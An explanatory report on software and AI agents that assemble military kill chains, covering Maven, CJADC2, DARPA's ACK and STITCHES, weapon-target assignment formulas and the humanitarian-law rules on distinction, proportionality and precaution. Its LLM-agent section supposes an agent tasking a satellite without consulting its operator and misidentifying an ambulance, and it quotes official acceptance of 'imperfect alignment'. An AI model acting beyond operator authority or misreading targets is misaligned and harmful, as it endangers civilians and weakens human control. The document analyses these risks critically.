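# AI-Assembled Kill Chains in All-Domain Warfare: How They Work, What Humans Still Decide, and What the Law Requires

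## What a kill chain is and what changes when software assembles it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. American airmen have taught it since the late 1990s as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For most of that time, people assembled each chain by hand, often well before the attack, from equipment designed to work together. Several armed forces are now building software to do part of this work during combat. The software identifies which aircraft, ships, satellites, ground units and cyber tools are available at that moment, then proposes which sensor should watch a target, which data link should carry the sensor's data and which weapon should strike. Combining forces across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace in this way is called all-domain warfare.

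The law on whom and what an army may attack is the same whether people or software assemble the kill chain. But using software can change the point in the chain at which a person makes the judgement the law requires, and how much time that person has to make it.

### One strike in six steps

Suppose a rocket launcher repeatedly fires from a wooded valley, then drives off and hides, and the force under fire wants to destroy it. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the official U.S. procedure for doing so.

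In the find step, a drone searching the valley detects a vehicle of about the right size beside a farm track. The vehicle is only a candidate target at this point. In the fix step, staff use a better camera to identify it and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. Positive identification means establishing whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is, then, if they can tell, what it is about to do. Staff also estimate how long it will stay where it is. If they mistake a farm lorry for a launcher, the strike will destroy the lorry even if every later step is carried out perfectly.

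The track step keeps the vehicle in view. If clouds hide the valley for five minutes, nobody can be sure that the vehicle that emerges is the one they identified, and the work goes back to the fix step, or even the find step.

The fourth step, "target", has a confusing name because staff are already watching the target by then. They choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, estimate the harm to nearby people and property, check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps, and it includes most of the legal work. In the fifth step, "engage", someone confirms again that the vehicle is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. In the sixth, "assess", sensors observe the site again and staff decide whether a second strike is necessary. NATO (2016)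 adds "exploit" before "assess".

In practice, the steps overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher may complete the find and fix steps almost at once. Staff can also work backwards through recorded video to trace the launcher to its depot. The Air Force applies the same six steps to jamming and space operations, which need not involve an explosion, so specialists say "effector" instead of "weapon".

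The time available for these steps depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan or an air tasking order, the schedule of missions that an air headquarters prepares over roughly three or four days. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that, and it may have to be finished in minutes. The Air Force warns against assuming that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. It also says the steps have the same substance in both cases. That is true on paper, but the Air Force acknowledges in the same publication that when time is short, coordination suffers, as do the choice of fuse and direction of attack and sometimes the choice of munition, and the risk of harm to civilians and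 friendly troops rises.

Software that assembles kill chains is mainly useful in dynamic targeting, where attacks already received the least checking. It could perform checks that a hurried staff would skip, or it could let a commander carry out many more hurried attacks, each with as little checking as before. The technology itself does not determine which happens.

### From a fixed chain to a kill web

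In the Middle East wars of the past two decades, a flight of F-16s could circle over an assigned area for hours, waiting for the air operations centre to authorise a weapon release. In *Winning the Kill Chain Competition*, Penney (2023) uses this example to describe the US Air Force's existing kill chains as rigid, with set relationships between a limited mix of sensors, aircraft and weapons. The advantage of such a chain is that engineers and crews know how its parts behave together, because those parts have always worked together. Its weakness is that one radar aircraft may serve several steps of many chains, so an enemy who shoots it down breaks all of them.

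The alternative is a kill web, a network of sensors, links and weapons that can form many different chains. In Penney's example, a satellite detects something and an aircraft fixes and tracks it. A battle manager on the ground then assigns a bomber, a satellite guides the bomber's weapons, and another airborne sensor inspects the damage. For the Mitchell Institute, the air-power think tank where Penney works, the attraction is that more compatible and connected pieces provide more routes from detection to strike. A force might have four sensors that can find a target, four that can track it, three command posts and five weapons. Tied into separate fixed sets, they make three chains. If every piece can exchange data with every other, they make 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240.

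Pentagon officials use the ride-hailing service Uber as an analogy for what they want, according to the Congressional Research Service report that USNI News published as *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). The analogy fairly describes the matching problem. But the hard part of targeting is establishing who the target is, whereas an Uber passenger has requested the car and can tell the driver who he is.

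A web with 240 routes is harder to manage than a fixed chain. For a fixed chain, engineers worked out in peacetime whether a given radar locates targets accurately enough for a given missile. In a web, somebody has to work this out during the fight, possibly for a combination that nobody has tried. Penney notes that pieces with similar functions may not be interchangeable, since the precision of the sensor and the delay in the data link have to suit the target. She also thinks the complexity is too much for battle managers to handle unaided, and asks for automated tools to find the options and pair targets with weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded software for this choice. The automation is therefore partly a consequence of the web, because an air force that wants the extra routes will find it difficult to do without software that picks among them.

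Penney recommends linking the right systems rather than all of them. She also recommends buying more stealth aircraft that can complete all six steps alone when an enemy jams the network, so her plan keeps the fixed chain in its most expensive form.

### Recognising, recommending and attacking

People debating "AI targeting" in public tend to conflate three things that fail in different ways and fall under different rules: software that recognises objects, software that recommends what to do about them, and weapons that attack on their own.

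Recognition software labels what is in an image, and its typical error is a wrong label. In the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, algorithms trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

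Recommendation software uses the labels to propose a course of action, meaning which forces do what, when and by what route. A separate component of Maven, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", suggests an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target. Software of this kind can propose a bomb that is too large for the street even when every label is correct, and it can build an otherwise sound plan on a false label. Lawyers call it a decision-support system, because a person formally takes the decision. Palantir, the data-analysis company that makes Maven, says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

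An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on such weapons. A system that only recommends targets doesn't meet this definition as long as a person approves each strike, even if that person approves every recommendation. The fact that a system "is not an autonomous weapon" therefore shows little about how carefully people review its recommendations.

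*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, describes an invented strike. One program flags unusual traffic at a disused community centre, another translates an intercepted text message, and a third scores the phone owner's likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten. An analyst then has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. In this part of the story, a human makes each formal decision and no autonomous weapon appears. The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows how one program's guess can reach the next program as a fact.

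### Maven and the American plan

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a narrow experiment in using machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, because Pentagon analysts had more footage than they could watch. Google, the first contractor, declined to renew its contract in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir took over and turned the labelling tool into a command-and-control platform. Palantir says the platform draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Users can also ask it questions in ordinary language, a feature that ran on Anthropic's Claude until a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put the arrangement in doubt.

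Funding for Maven has grown. Reuters, in a report Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), describes a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and up to $1.3 billion from May 2025. It also reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, in a letter of 9 March 2026, ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September 2026. That status gives a program stable long-term funding.

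*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in that year's campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day. Both men speak for the institution that buys the system, and the number of targets struck does not show what share Maven found or how many were what the staff believed them to be.

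Not all of the 100,000 users choose targets. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon now runs logistics, readiness and budgeting work on Maven. Stanley told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Harper (2026) reported in November, in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, that the Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven.

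Maven is a product that serves a larger Pentagon effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), and people often confuse the two. The Pentagon started the effort in 2019 to connect "any sensor to any shooter in any domain" (Vergun, 2022, *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*). "Combined" was added to the name in 2023 as a signal to allies, an official told Demarest (2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). In February 2024 the deputy secretary of defense announced a "minimum viable" version, which had grown out of a series of experiments (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*).

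*Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, points out that CJADC2 is a concept rather than a system. It also found that six years in, the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation, with no framework for measuring progress. GAO still listed all three of the report's recommendations as open in July 2026. These findings make it doubtful that an American commander can already draw on every sensor and every weapon.

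As of late 2026, the United States has fielded a platform that merges data, labels objects and suggests which weapon to use on which target. The underlying infrastructure is still in trials. The Army has tested its Next Generation Command and Control with two divisions, including in a May 2026 exercise under cyber and electronic attack. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* announced a shared data layer and a move from prototypes towards delivery. In Osborn's (2026) *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, an officer from one of the divisions said the tools let it move faster than it had before, but he gave no figures. The "Agent Network" is further off. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out plans in January to use AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, for work "from campaign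 planning to kill chain execution". The strategy commits the department to developing and experimenting with such agents, but not to fielding them.

### Other armed forces

China's counterpart is called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) describes it as either China's own version of the American scheme or a countermeasure to it. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power describes it more fully as a network that uses big data and AI to find weak points in the American operational system, so that forces from several domains can strike them together. Because these are American accounts of Chinese thinking, they are decent evidence of what American planners fear but weaker evidence of what Chinese units can do today.

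Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended building a "digital targeting web" by 2027, and the government accepted the recommendation. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025.

Israel and Ukraine have built their systems in wartime. In November 2023 the Israel Defense Forces described Habsora ("the Gospel") on their website as an AI system that quickly recommends targets to intelligence analysts. The stated goal was a complete match between the system's recommendation and the identification a person makes. By that account, Habsora is recommendation software. Ukraine's Delta, which the government formally adopted in February 2023, puts drone video, satellite images and reports from units onto a shared map. Its role is closer to merging data than to choosing weapons. Ukrainian forces also received target coordinates from the American Maven system in 2022.

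### The case for speed

Officers who want this software nearly always justify it by speed, and their reasons are worth considering as they state them.

One reason to have software assemble kill chains is that many targets move quickly. Penney cites a former defense official's estimate that roughly 80 per cent of targets in the opening phase of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be mobile or quick to relocate, which would leave minutes or less to complete a chain. Thousands of chains would also have to be completed at nearly the same time, across thousands of square miles. The Army also cites the volume of data. In *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023), its undersecretary, Gabe Camarillo, complained of "too much" data, and officers expect AI to let commanders decide well before their opponents do. Another reason is to save labour.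 The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people.

The remaining reason is how the opponent plans to fight. According to Penney, Chinese officers studied the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that they should attack the sensors, links and command posts that hold American forces together. A military that expects such attacks wants spare routes and wants to finish each chain before the enemy can cut it. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) states the general goal, which is to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle".

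Much of this argument is persuasive for the war it describes, because a launcher that escapes will fire again and may hit civilians. But the 80 per cent figure comes from one unnamed official and concerns Taiwan. It does not carry over to a campaign against bunkers, factories and headquarters, most of which will still be there the next day. Some of the remedies Penney lists, such as quicker missiles and aircraft that get closer, also have nothing to do with deciding faster. The opponent's officers can make the same argument about the Americans, so it sets no limit on how fast either side should try to become.

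Speed can also refer to how quickly the military adopts AI, which is what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant by "Speed wins; speed dominates" in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In strike planning, a staff that receives a proposed plan in one minute instead of an hour gains 59 minutes, and could use some of them for checking. The 2022 strategy instead describes future "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", which are permissions that commanders grant in advance and that take effect when a described event occurs. A person still approves the type of situation, but does so before seeing the particular one.

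### The rules on targeting

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and its main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties, including China, Russia, Ukraine and every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye. Israel is not a party, and the United States and Iran signed but did not ratify. States outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from general practice which states accept as obligatory. Those rules include the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution in some form. The United States accepts many of the treaty's rules as customary law but disputes some of their wording.

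Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only against fighters and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school is therefore protected, but may lose that protection if it is full of rocket crews. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects such as houses and schools. The United States rejected any such legal presumption in its reservations to NATO targeting doctrine, arguing that it may demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to the treaty when it revised its law-of-war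 manual in July 2023. The disagreement is directly relevant to software that expresses identity as a score.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no ratio for comparing the two, and they have no common unit. The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect from the information he had, so the number of people the attack actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful.

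Article 57 sets out the precautions required in attack. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. In the launcher example, verification belongs mostly to the fix step and the choice of weapon to the target step, while the duty to call off the attack lasts until the weapon can no longer be stopped. States commonly read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances. If software can redirect a second camera in seconds, a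 further look becomes practicable where it once was not, so on that reading better software increases what its users are legally required to do.

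## How software assembles a kill chain

Staff have identified the rocket launcher in the wooded valley and expect it to stay under the trees for another twenty minutes. The force has ten sensors that could watch it, five command posts that could run the attack and eight weapons in the area. Somebody has to pick one of each, check that the three work together and send the orders before the launcher drives off. A human staff does this with a map, a chat window and many phone calls. It often settles on a combination it has used before, while software can consider far more combinations.

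Public descriptions of such software give little detail but agree on the outline. The software lists the available assets, combines them, discards the combinations that break a rule, scores the rest, shows a person the best few and sends out the orders. In the Air Force's scheme, most of this falls under the "target" step. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, divided the work into 28 functions and put six in that step: nominating a way to engage, ranking the target against others, working out the time available, keeping the track, selecting the attack option and checking the rules of engagement. They used their own judgement to score how well different AI methods might suit each function, so their list is a good guide to the work involved but not evidence that AI does it well.

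### From a list of assets to an order

The software's plans depend on a list of the available aircraft, guns, satellites, jammers and other assets. For each one, the list must record what it can do, where it is, how long it can stay there, who may give it orders and what it is already doing. Some of this information arrives automatically, and staff type in some of it. If the list shows four hours of fuel for a drone that has only one, every plan that uses the drone is wrong, and the later steps are unlikely to catch the mistake because they treat the record as correct. Maven draws on many sources, so such an error can enter in many places.

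Ten sensors, five command posts and eight weapons make 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 possible chains for one target. If the targets are three launchers, and every asset can serve all three, there are 400 × 400 × 400 = 64 million combinations. Limiting each weapon to one target still leaves 42 million. A person who spent one second on each of the 64 million would need about two years.

Most of these combinations are unusable, and the next step removes them. Some are physically unworkable because the weapon is out of range, the sensor cannot locate the launcher precisely enough for that weapon, or the aircraft would arrive after the launcher had gone. Others break rules that people have entered. For example, the blast might reach a building on the no-strike list, or the commander might have no authority over the aircraft.

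The software discards chains before anyone sees them, so some mistakes in this step are hard to notice. If a rule is missing, an unlawful option can reach the screen, where someone may object to it. But if the software wrongly discards a lawful option, nobody knows to object. Suppose the stock record shows that the unit has run out of small guided munitions, although a lorry delivered twelve that morning. The software drops every chain that uses one, and the commander chooses among large bombs. She can't take the precaution that Article 57 requires, because she doesn't know that the smaller munitions are available.

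The software then scores each surviving chain using a formula that engineers call a utility function. Johnson and colleagues describe it as a way of ranking alternatives by things like preferences, perceived payoffs and the acceptable level of risk. Someone has to supply those preferences and decide how much risk is acceptable before the software can rank the chains.

The software gives the commander a shortlist. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven. In them, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares nearby aircraft or other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike, all on one screen. CSIS doesn't name expected civilian harm among the factors compared, but it lists those factors only as examples, so Maven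 may still consider it. A shortlist's order can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the top option is slightly or much better than the next.

Once the commander has chosen, the software sends each operator a task in a format that the operator's equipment accepts. This is hard in a kill web, where the drone, the command post and the gun may never have exchanged a message before.

### DARPA's marketplace

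DARPA tried to build this process for all domains at once in its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) project. *ACK*, the agency's page on the project, lists three obstacles. Commanders know little or nothing about what forces in other domains could offer them. Each domain has its own missions and chain of authority, so it's hard to say what the Navy gives up when it lends a ship to the Army. Someone also has to compare the resulting options quickly.

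ACK borrows from online shopping and auctions. Units that need an effect act as customers, units that can provide one act as suppliers, and software that DARPA calls a "Virtual Liaison" links them to a "Capability Marketplace" of bids and offers. Tim Grayson, then head of the DARPA office behind the project, said in C4ISRNET's *A weapon system ‘raises its hand’ if available under DARPA program* that an available asset "raises its hand". The advantage over a central planner is that nobody has to know everything. The people who run a ship know better than a distant headquarters whether they can spare it, and in principle their offer can reflect that. Grayson also said that ACK looks for a "good enough" option, which is sensible when there are only twenty minutes to decide.

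Suppliers in this market can offer an effect without revealing how they will produce it. DARPA presents this as a benefit because it protects secret capabilities, and Grayson said, "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care." But it creates a legal difficulty, because the choice of weapon and the direction of attack largely determine who else gets hurt. If the customer sees only an offer to destroy the launcher by 14:20, somebody on the supplier's side has to assess the harm, and that person needs to know about any houses nearby. DARPA's public description doesn't specify whose job this is. ACK also deliberately leaves out route planning. A jet or a missile has to fly through airspace that others are using, and DARPA gave that problem to a separate project called ASTARTE.

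A marketplace works only if the buyer's computer can read the seller's messages. The usual solution is a common standard, which requires everyone to upgrade. DARPA's other tool, STITCHES, instead writes a translator between two existing systems without changing either. In DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), the officer in charge of STITCHES pointed out that new equipment has to work with systems deployed more than 40 years ago. Such a translator saves years, but it also has to be checked, because one that mishandled a time stamp would deliver an old position in a correctly formatted message.

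Both tools were used in an Air Force demonstration from 31 August to 4 September 2020, with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. An air commander had to decide quickly how to meet incoming threats. STITCHES connected the machines, while ACK analysed thousands of options and recommended a set of assets and a "play" (a ready-made pattern of orders). After the commander chose, ACK sent the play to an incident-management application and a ground-based fire-control system. These used automated messages over Link 16, a military data link, to scramble fighters and intercept cruise missiles.

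The demonstration is decent evidence that the whole sequence can run with real equipment, from listing assets to sending orders. It is much weaker evidence that the software chooses well. DARPA's announcement doesn't report how many times the team ran the scenario, how often the recommendation was poor, or what a human staff would have done in the same time, a comparison the Air Force has since taken up in its planning experiments. Air defence is also an easier case than judging a vehicle beside a farm track, because a cruise missile heading for a base is a clear threat and there are usually few civilians in the sky around it. Civilians are sometimes present, however, and Johnson and colleagues begin their study with the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

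### The assignment problem

The mathematics of matching weapons to targets is much older than kill webs. Researchers have worked on what they call the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. There are several targets, some worth more than others, and a limited stock of weapons, each with some chance of destroying each target. The task is to share out the weapons so that as little enemy value as possible is likely to survive. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

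minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of that type the plan sends against it. The product, Π, is the chance the target survives all the weapons sent against it, and the sum, Σ, adds up the expected surviving value over all targets. The plan cannot use more weapons of any type than the force has.

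Suppose a target is worth 10 points and each missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. The first missile reduces the target's expected surviving value by 7 points, to 3. A second reduces it by only 2.1 more, to 0.9, so it would do more good against a target with no missile assigned that is worth over 3 points. Most of the problem's difficulty comes from such trade-offs, since moving one missile changes how much the others can gain.

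The formula multiplies the chances, which is correct only if the weapons succeed or fail independently. Two missiles that rely on the same wrong coordinates will both miss. A kill web makes this more likely because many chains can share one good sensor. A plan that looks safe because it uses two weapons may depend on a single measurement.

For a long time the obstacle was computation. Mathematicians proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Ahuja and colleagues report that no earlier exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Theirs solved cases with 80 of each and, within a few seconds, came close to the best answer for 200 of each. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that scales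 to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop.

So an ordinary computer can now solve at least the textbook version of the problem, at a size larger than most battles would need. This version is static, meaning it assumes that every target is known and that all the weapons fire in one round. In the dynamic version, staff look at the results of each round before planning the next. The textbook version also ignores sensors and data links, and it takes the values V and the chances p as given. In a real campaign, people have to estimate both, and if their estimates are bad, a better algorithm will still base its plan on them.

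Choosing a plan is also harder when the planner has more than one goal. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds a second goal, keeping down the cost of firing the weapons. There is then no single best plan, only a set of plans that cannot be improved on damage without doing worse on cost. The paper also describes a common shortcut, subtracting one quantity from the other and ranking the plans by the difference. This works reasonably well if both quantities are measured in money. The proportionality test sets no exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage, so anyone who uses the shortcut there has to invent one.

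### Two ways to hit the launcher

Suppose the launcher has stopped near a clinic, and the software has reduced the 400 chains to two. The following numbers are invented. Destroying the launcher is worth 10 points. Both chains use the same drone, which has a 0.9 chance of keeping the launcher in view, and the same data link, which has a 0.95 chance of delivering its position in time. Chain A drops a large bomb with a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher, while Chain B fires a small munition with a 0.7 chance.

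Chain A therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684, and chain B with 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.599. Staff expect A to harm 3 civilians and B to harm 0.5. (Half a civilian is an average. It could mean an even chance of harming one person or nobody.) The software scores each chain as the value of the target times the chance of success, minus a weight times the expected harm:

score = 10 × chance of success − weight × civilians harmed

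| Weight per civilian harmed | Score of A (large bomb) | Score of B (small munition) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | A |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.9 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | B |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | B |
| 15 | −38.2 | −1.5 | Neither, if not attacking scores 0 |

The two chains score equally at a weight of about 0.34. The software recommends the bomb below that weight and the small munition above it. The valley, the launcher and the clinic are the same in every row of the table. Whoever set the weight made a judgement about civilian lives that the commander may never see, because the screen shows only which chain ranks higher.

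If the launcher is worth 10 points and each harmed civilian subtracts 0.34, the formula treats about 29 harmed civilians as equal to one launcher. Few officers would say that aloud, but an engineer could type 0.34 into a settings page without working out what it implies. The last row shows that the weight has to reach about 12, more than the launcher's own value, before the formula ranks leaving the launcher alone first. If the shortlist doesn't include that option, no weight will produce that recommendation.

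The value of the target matters just as much. Suppose the weight is 0.5, so the software recommends the small munition, and the launcher then fires on a town. The commander reasonably doubles the launcher's priority to 20 points. The two options now tie at a weight of 0.68, so the software switches to recommending the large bomb beside the clinic, even though nobody has changed the setting for civilian harm.

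Designers could avoid some of this by setting a fixed limit on expected harm, so that the discarding step removes chain A before scoring, although someone has to choose the limit. Or they could drop the single score and show the commander both figures, 68 per cent and 3 civilians against 60 per cent and 0.5. With two chains, the second design is better because the commander knowingly makes the trade-off herself. With several hundred surviving chains, someone still has to decide which ones she sees. CSIS gives no formula for how Maven ranks assets, so the example shows what can go wrong with this kind of score, not how Maven works.

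### What language models add

In the software described so far, people set the goals and rules before the operation begins. An LLM agent can accept new goals and rules while the operation is under way. Such an agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to tools and a memory of what it has already done. The philosopher Davidovic (2026) describes how one works in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, which argues more broadly that these agents displace human judgement. The model takes in an order and a description of the situation, then plans a series of steps. It carries out a step by calling a tool, such as a database, a search or a piece of code, and checks the result against the goal. It repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal.

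The most visible change is that a commander can give orders in ordinary language. Davidovic explains that programmers of older systems had to anticipate what a commander might care about, such as an object crossing a perimeter, and write the condition in advance. A commander who suddenly needed to know which of several trucks held a hostage could not ask the system. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that directs uncrewed vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

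Suppose the commander says, "Destroy the launcher before it moves, and keep the clinic out of it." An agent could turn this into sub-goals, such as keeping the launcher in view, finding the clinic's boundaries and asking which weapons are available. If cloud covers the valley, it could task a radar satellite without consulting the operator. If a second launcher appears, it could reorder the sub-goals. Davidovic also gives an example in which a radar reports a vehicle at 45 miles per hour, a camera reports one at 38, and the model infers that both are measuring the same vehicle under different conditions. Programmers would otherwise have to write a rule for each pair of sensors. But if there are two vehicles, and one is an ambulance, the agent has misidentified the ambulance as the launcher.

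A bigger problem in the order is the phrase "keep the clinic out of it". The commander might mean that no fragment may touch the building, that nobody inside may be hurt, or only that she prefers the smaller munition if it will do. Before any software can rank chains A and B, something has to turn her sentence into a limit or a weight. In the earlier example an engineer did this once, and an inspector could look up the setting. A language model might interpret each order anew, and since these models can respond differently to small changes in wording, two commanders who mean the same thing might get different weights. No published case shows this happening in combat, but the risk follows from how the models work and should be checked.

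### The Pentagon's agents: plans and evidence

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made Agent Network one of seven priority projects. The Department of War wanted military users to demonstrate it for the first time within six months. The department also told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It aimed to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. An agent may interpret the same order slightly differently after each model change, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

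The project launched on 25 June, about two weeks before the deadline. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners, and Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, provide the technology. The project is led by the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Officials said the first uses would be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

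The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. No public evidence contradicts this, but the statement covers one product in June 2026 and doesn't bind later ones. On the same day, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by NDTV that the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

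It is harder to establish what agents already do in targeting. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents and found that Maven includes language-model tools, among them Maven Agent Studio, which provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information. This is good evidence that the tools exist, but not that anyone has used them to choose a weapon. The best-known example of an assistant proposing courses of action is a 2023 Palantir demonstration, which used an imaginary scenario and included features the company was still planning. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a Scale AI blog post, describes agents that would have a precise sensor check an alarm from a crude one, and others that would test plans in thousands of simulations overnight. The company is selling this technology, and much of the description is in the future tense.

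Davidovic acknowledges the same gap. Her running example is Lattice, a battle-management product from the arms company Anduril, and she says there is no public evidence that LLM agents run it. She bases her forecast that armed forces will use agents for such work on the Pentagon's stated plans, similar uses in business and how well the technology fits the task. The forecast is reasonable, and the June announcement, which came after her paper, strengthens it, but neither is evidence of how often an agent misreads an order.

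Some sceptics think the technology can't do the job. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each fragment of text it handles, and will make things up if a problem needs more. This is a fair objection to asking a language model to sort through 64 million combinations by itself, but a weaker one when an agent passes the sorting to a conventional program, like the one Bertsimas and Paskov wrote, and handles only the conversation with the commander. The arithmetic will then probably be right, and the danger is that the agent gave the program the wrong problem.

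People also have to keep track of the agents. Army Cyber Command, which is building agents to defend and attack networks, says a human is currently in the loop for all their work. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), its commander described deciding task by task, daily and weekly, what the agents may do alone. This approach is careful, but it requires people to watch each agent closely. A Pentagon intelligence-security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that staff across the department can now build their own agents. The official was enthusiastic about this but conceded that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

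## Testing and legal review before a system is used

An armed force has more control over a system before fielding it than afterwards. It can test the software on practice problems to see how often its plans work, and have lawyers determine whether using it would be lawful. The US Air Force has run many such tests and published some of the results.

### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each experiment, software developers and military battle managers spend about two weeks together in Las Vegas, where the developers build tools for one part of planning and the battle managers try them on invented combat problems. The first experiment, in April 2025, involved American and Canadian personnel, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster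 battle management decisions*. The Air Force said afterwards that the software had made planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made.

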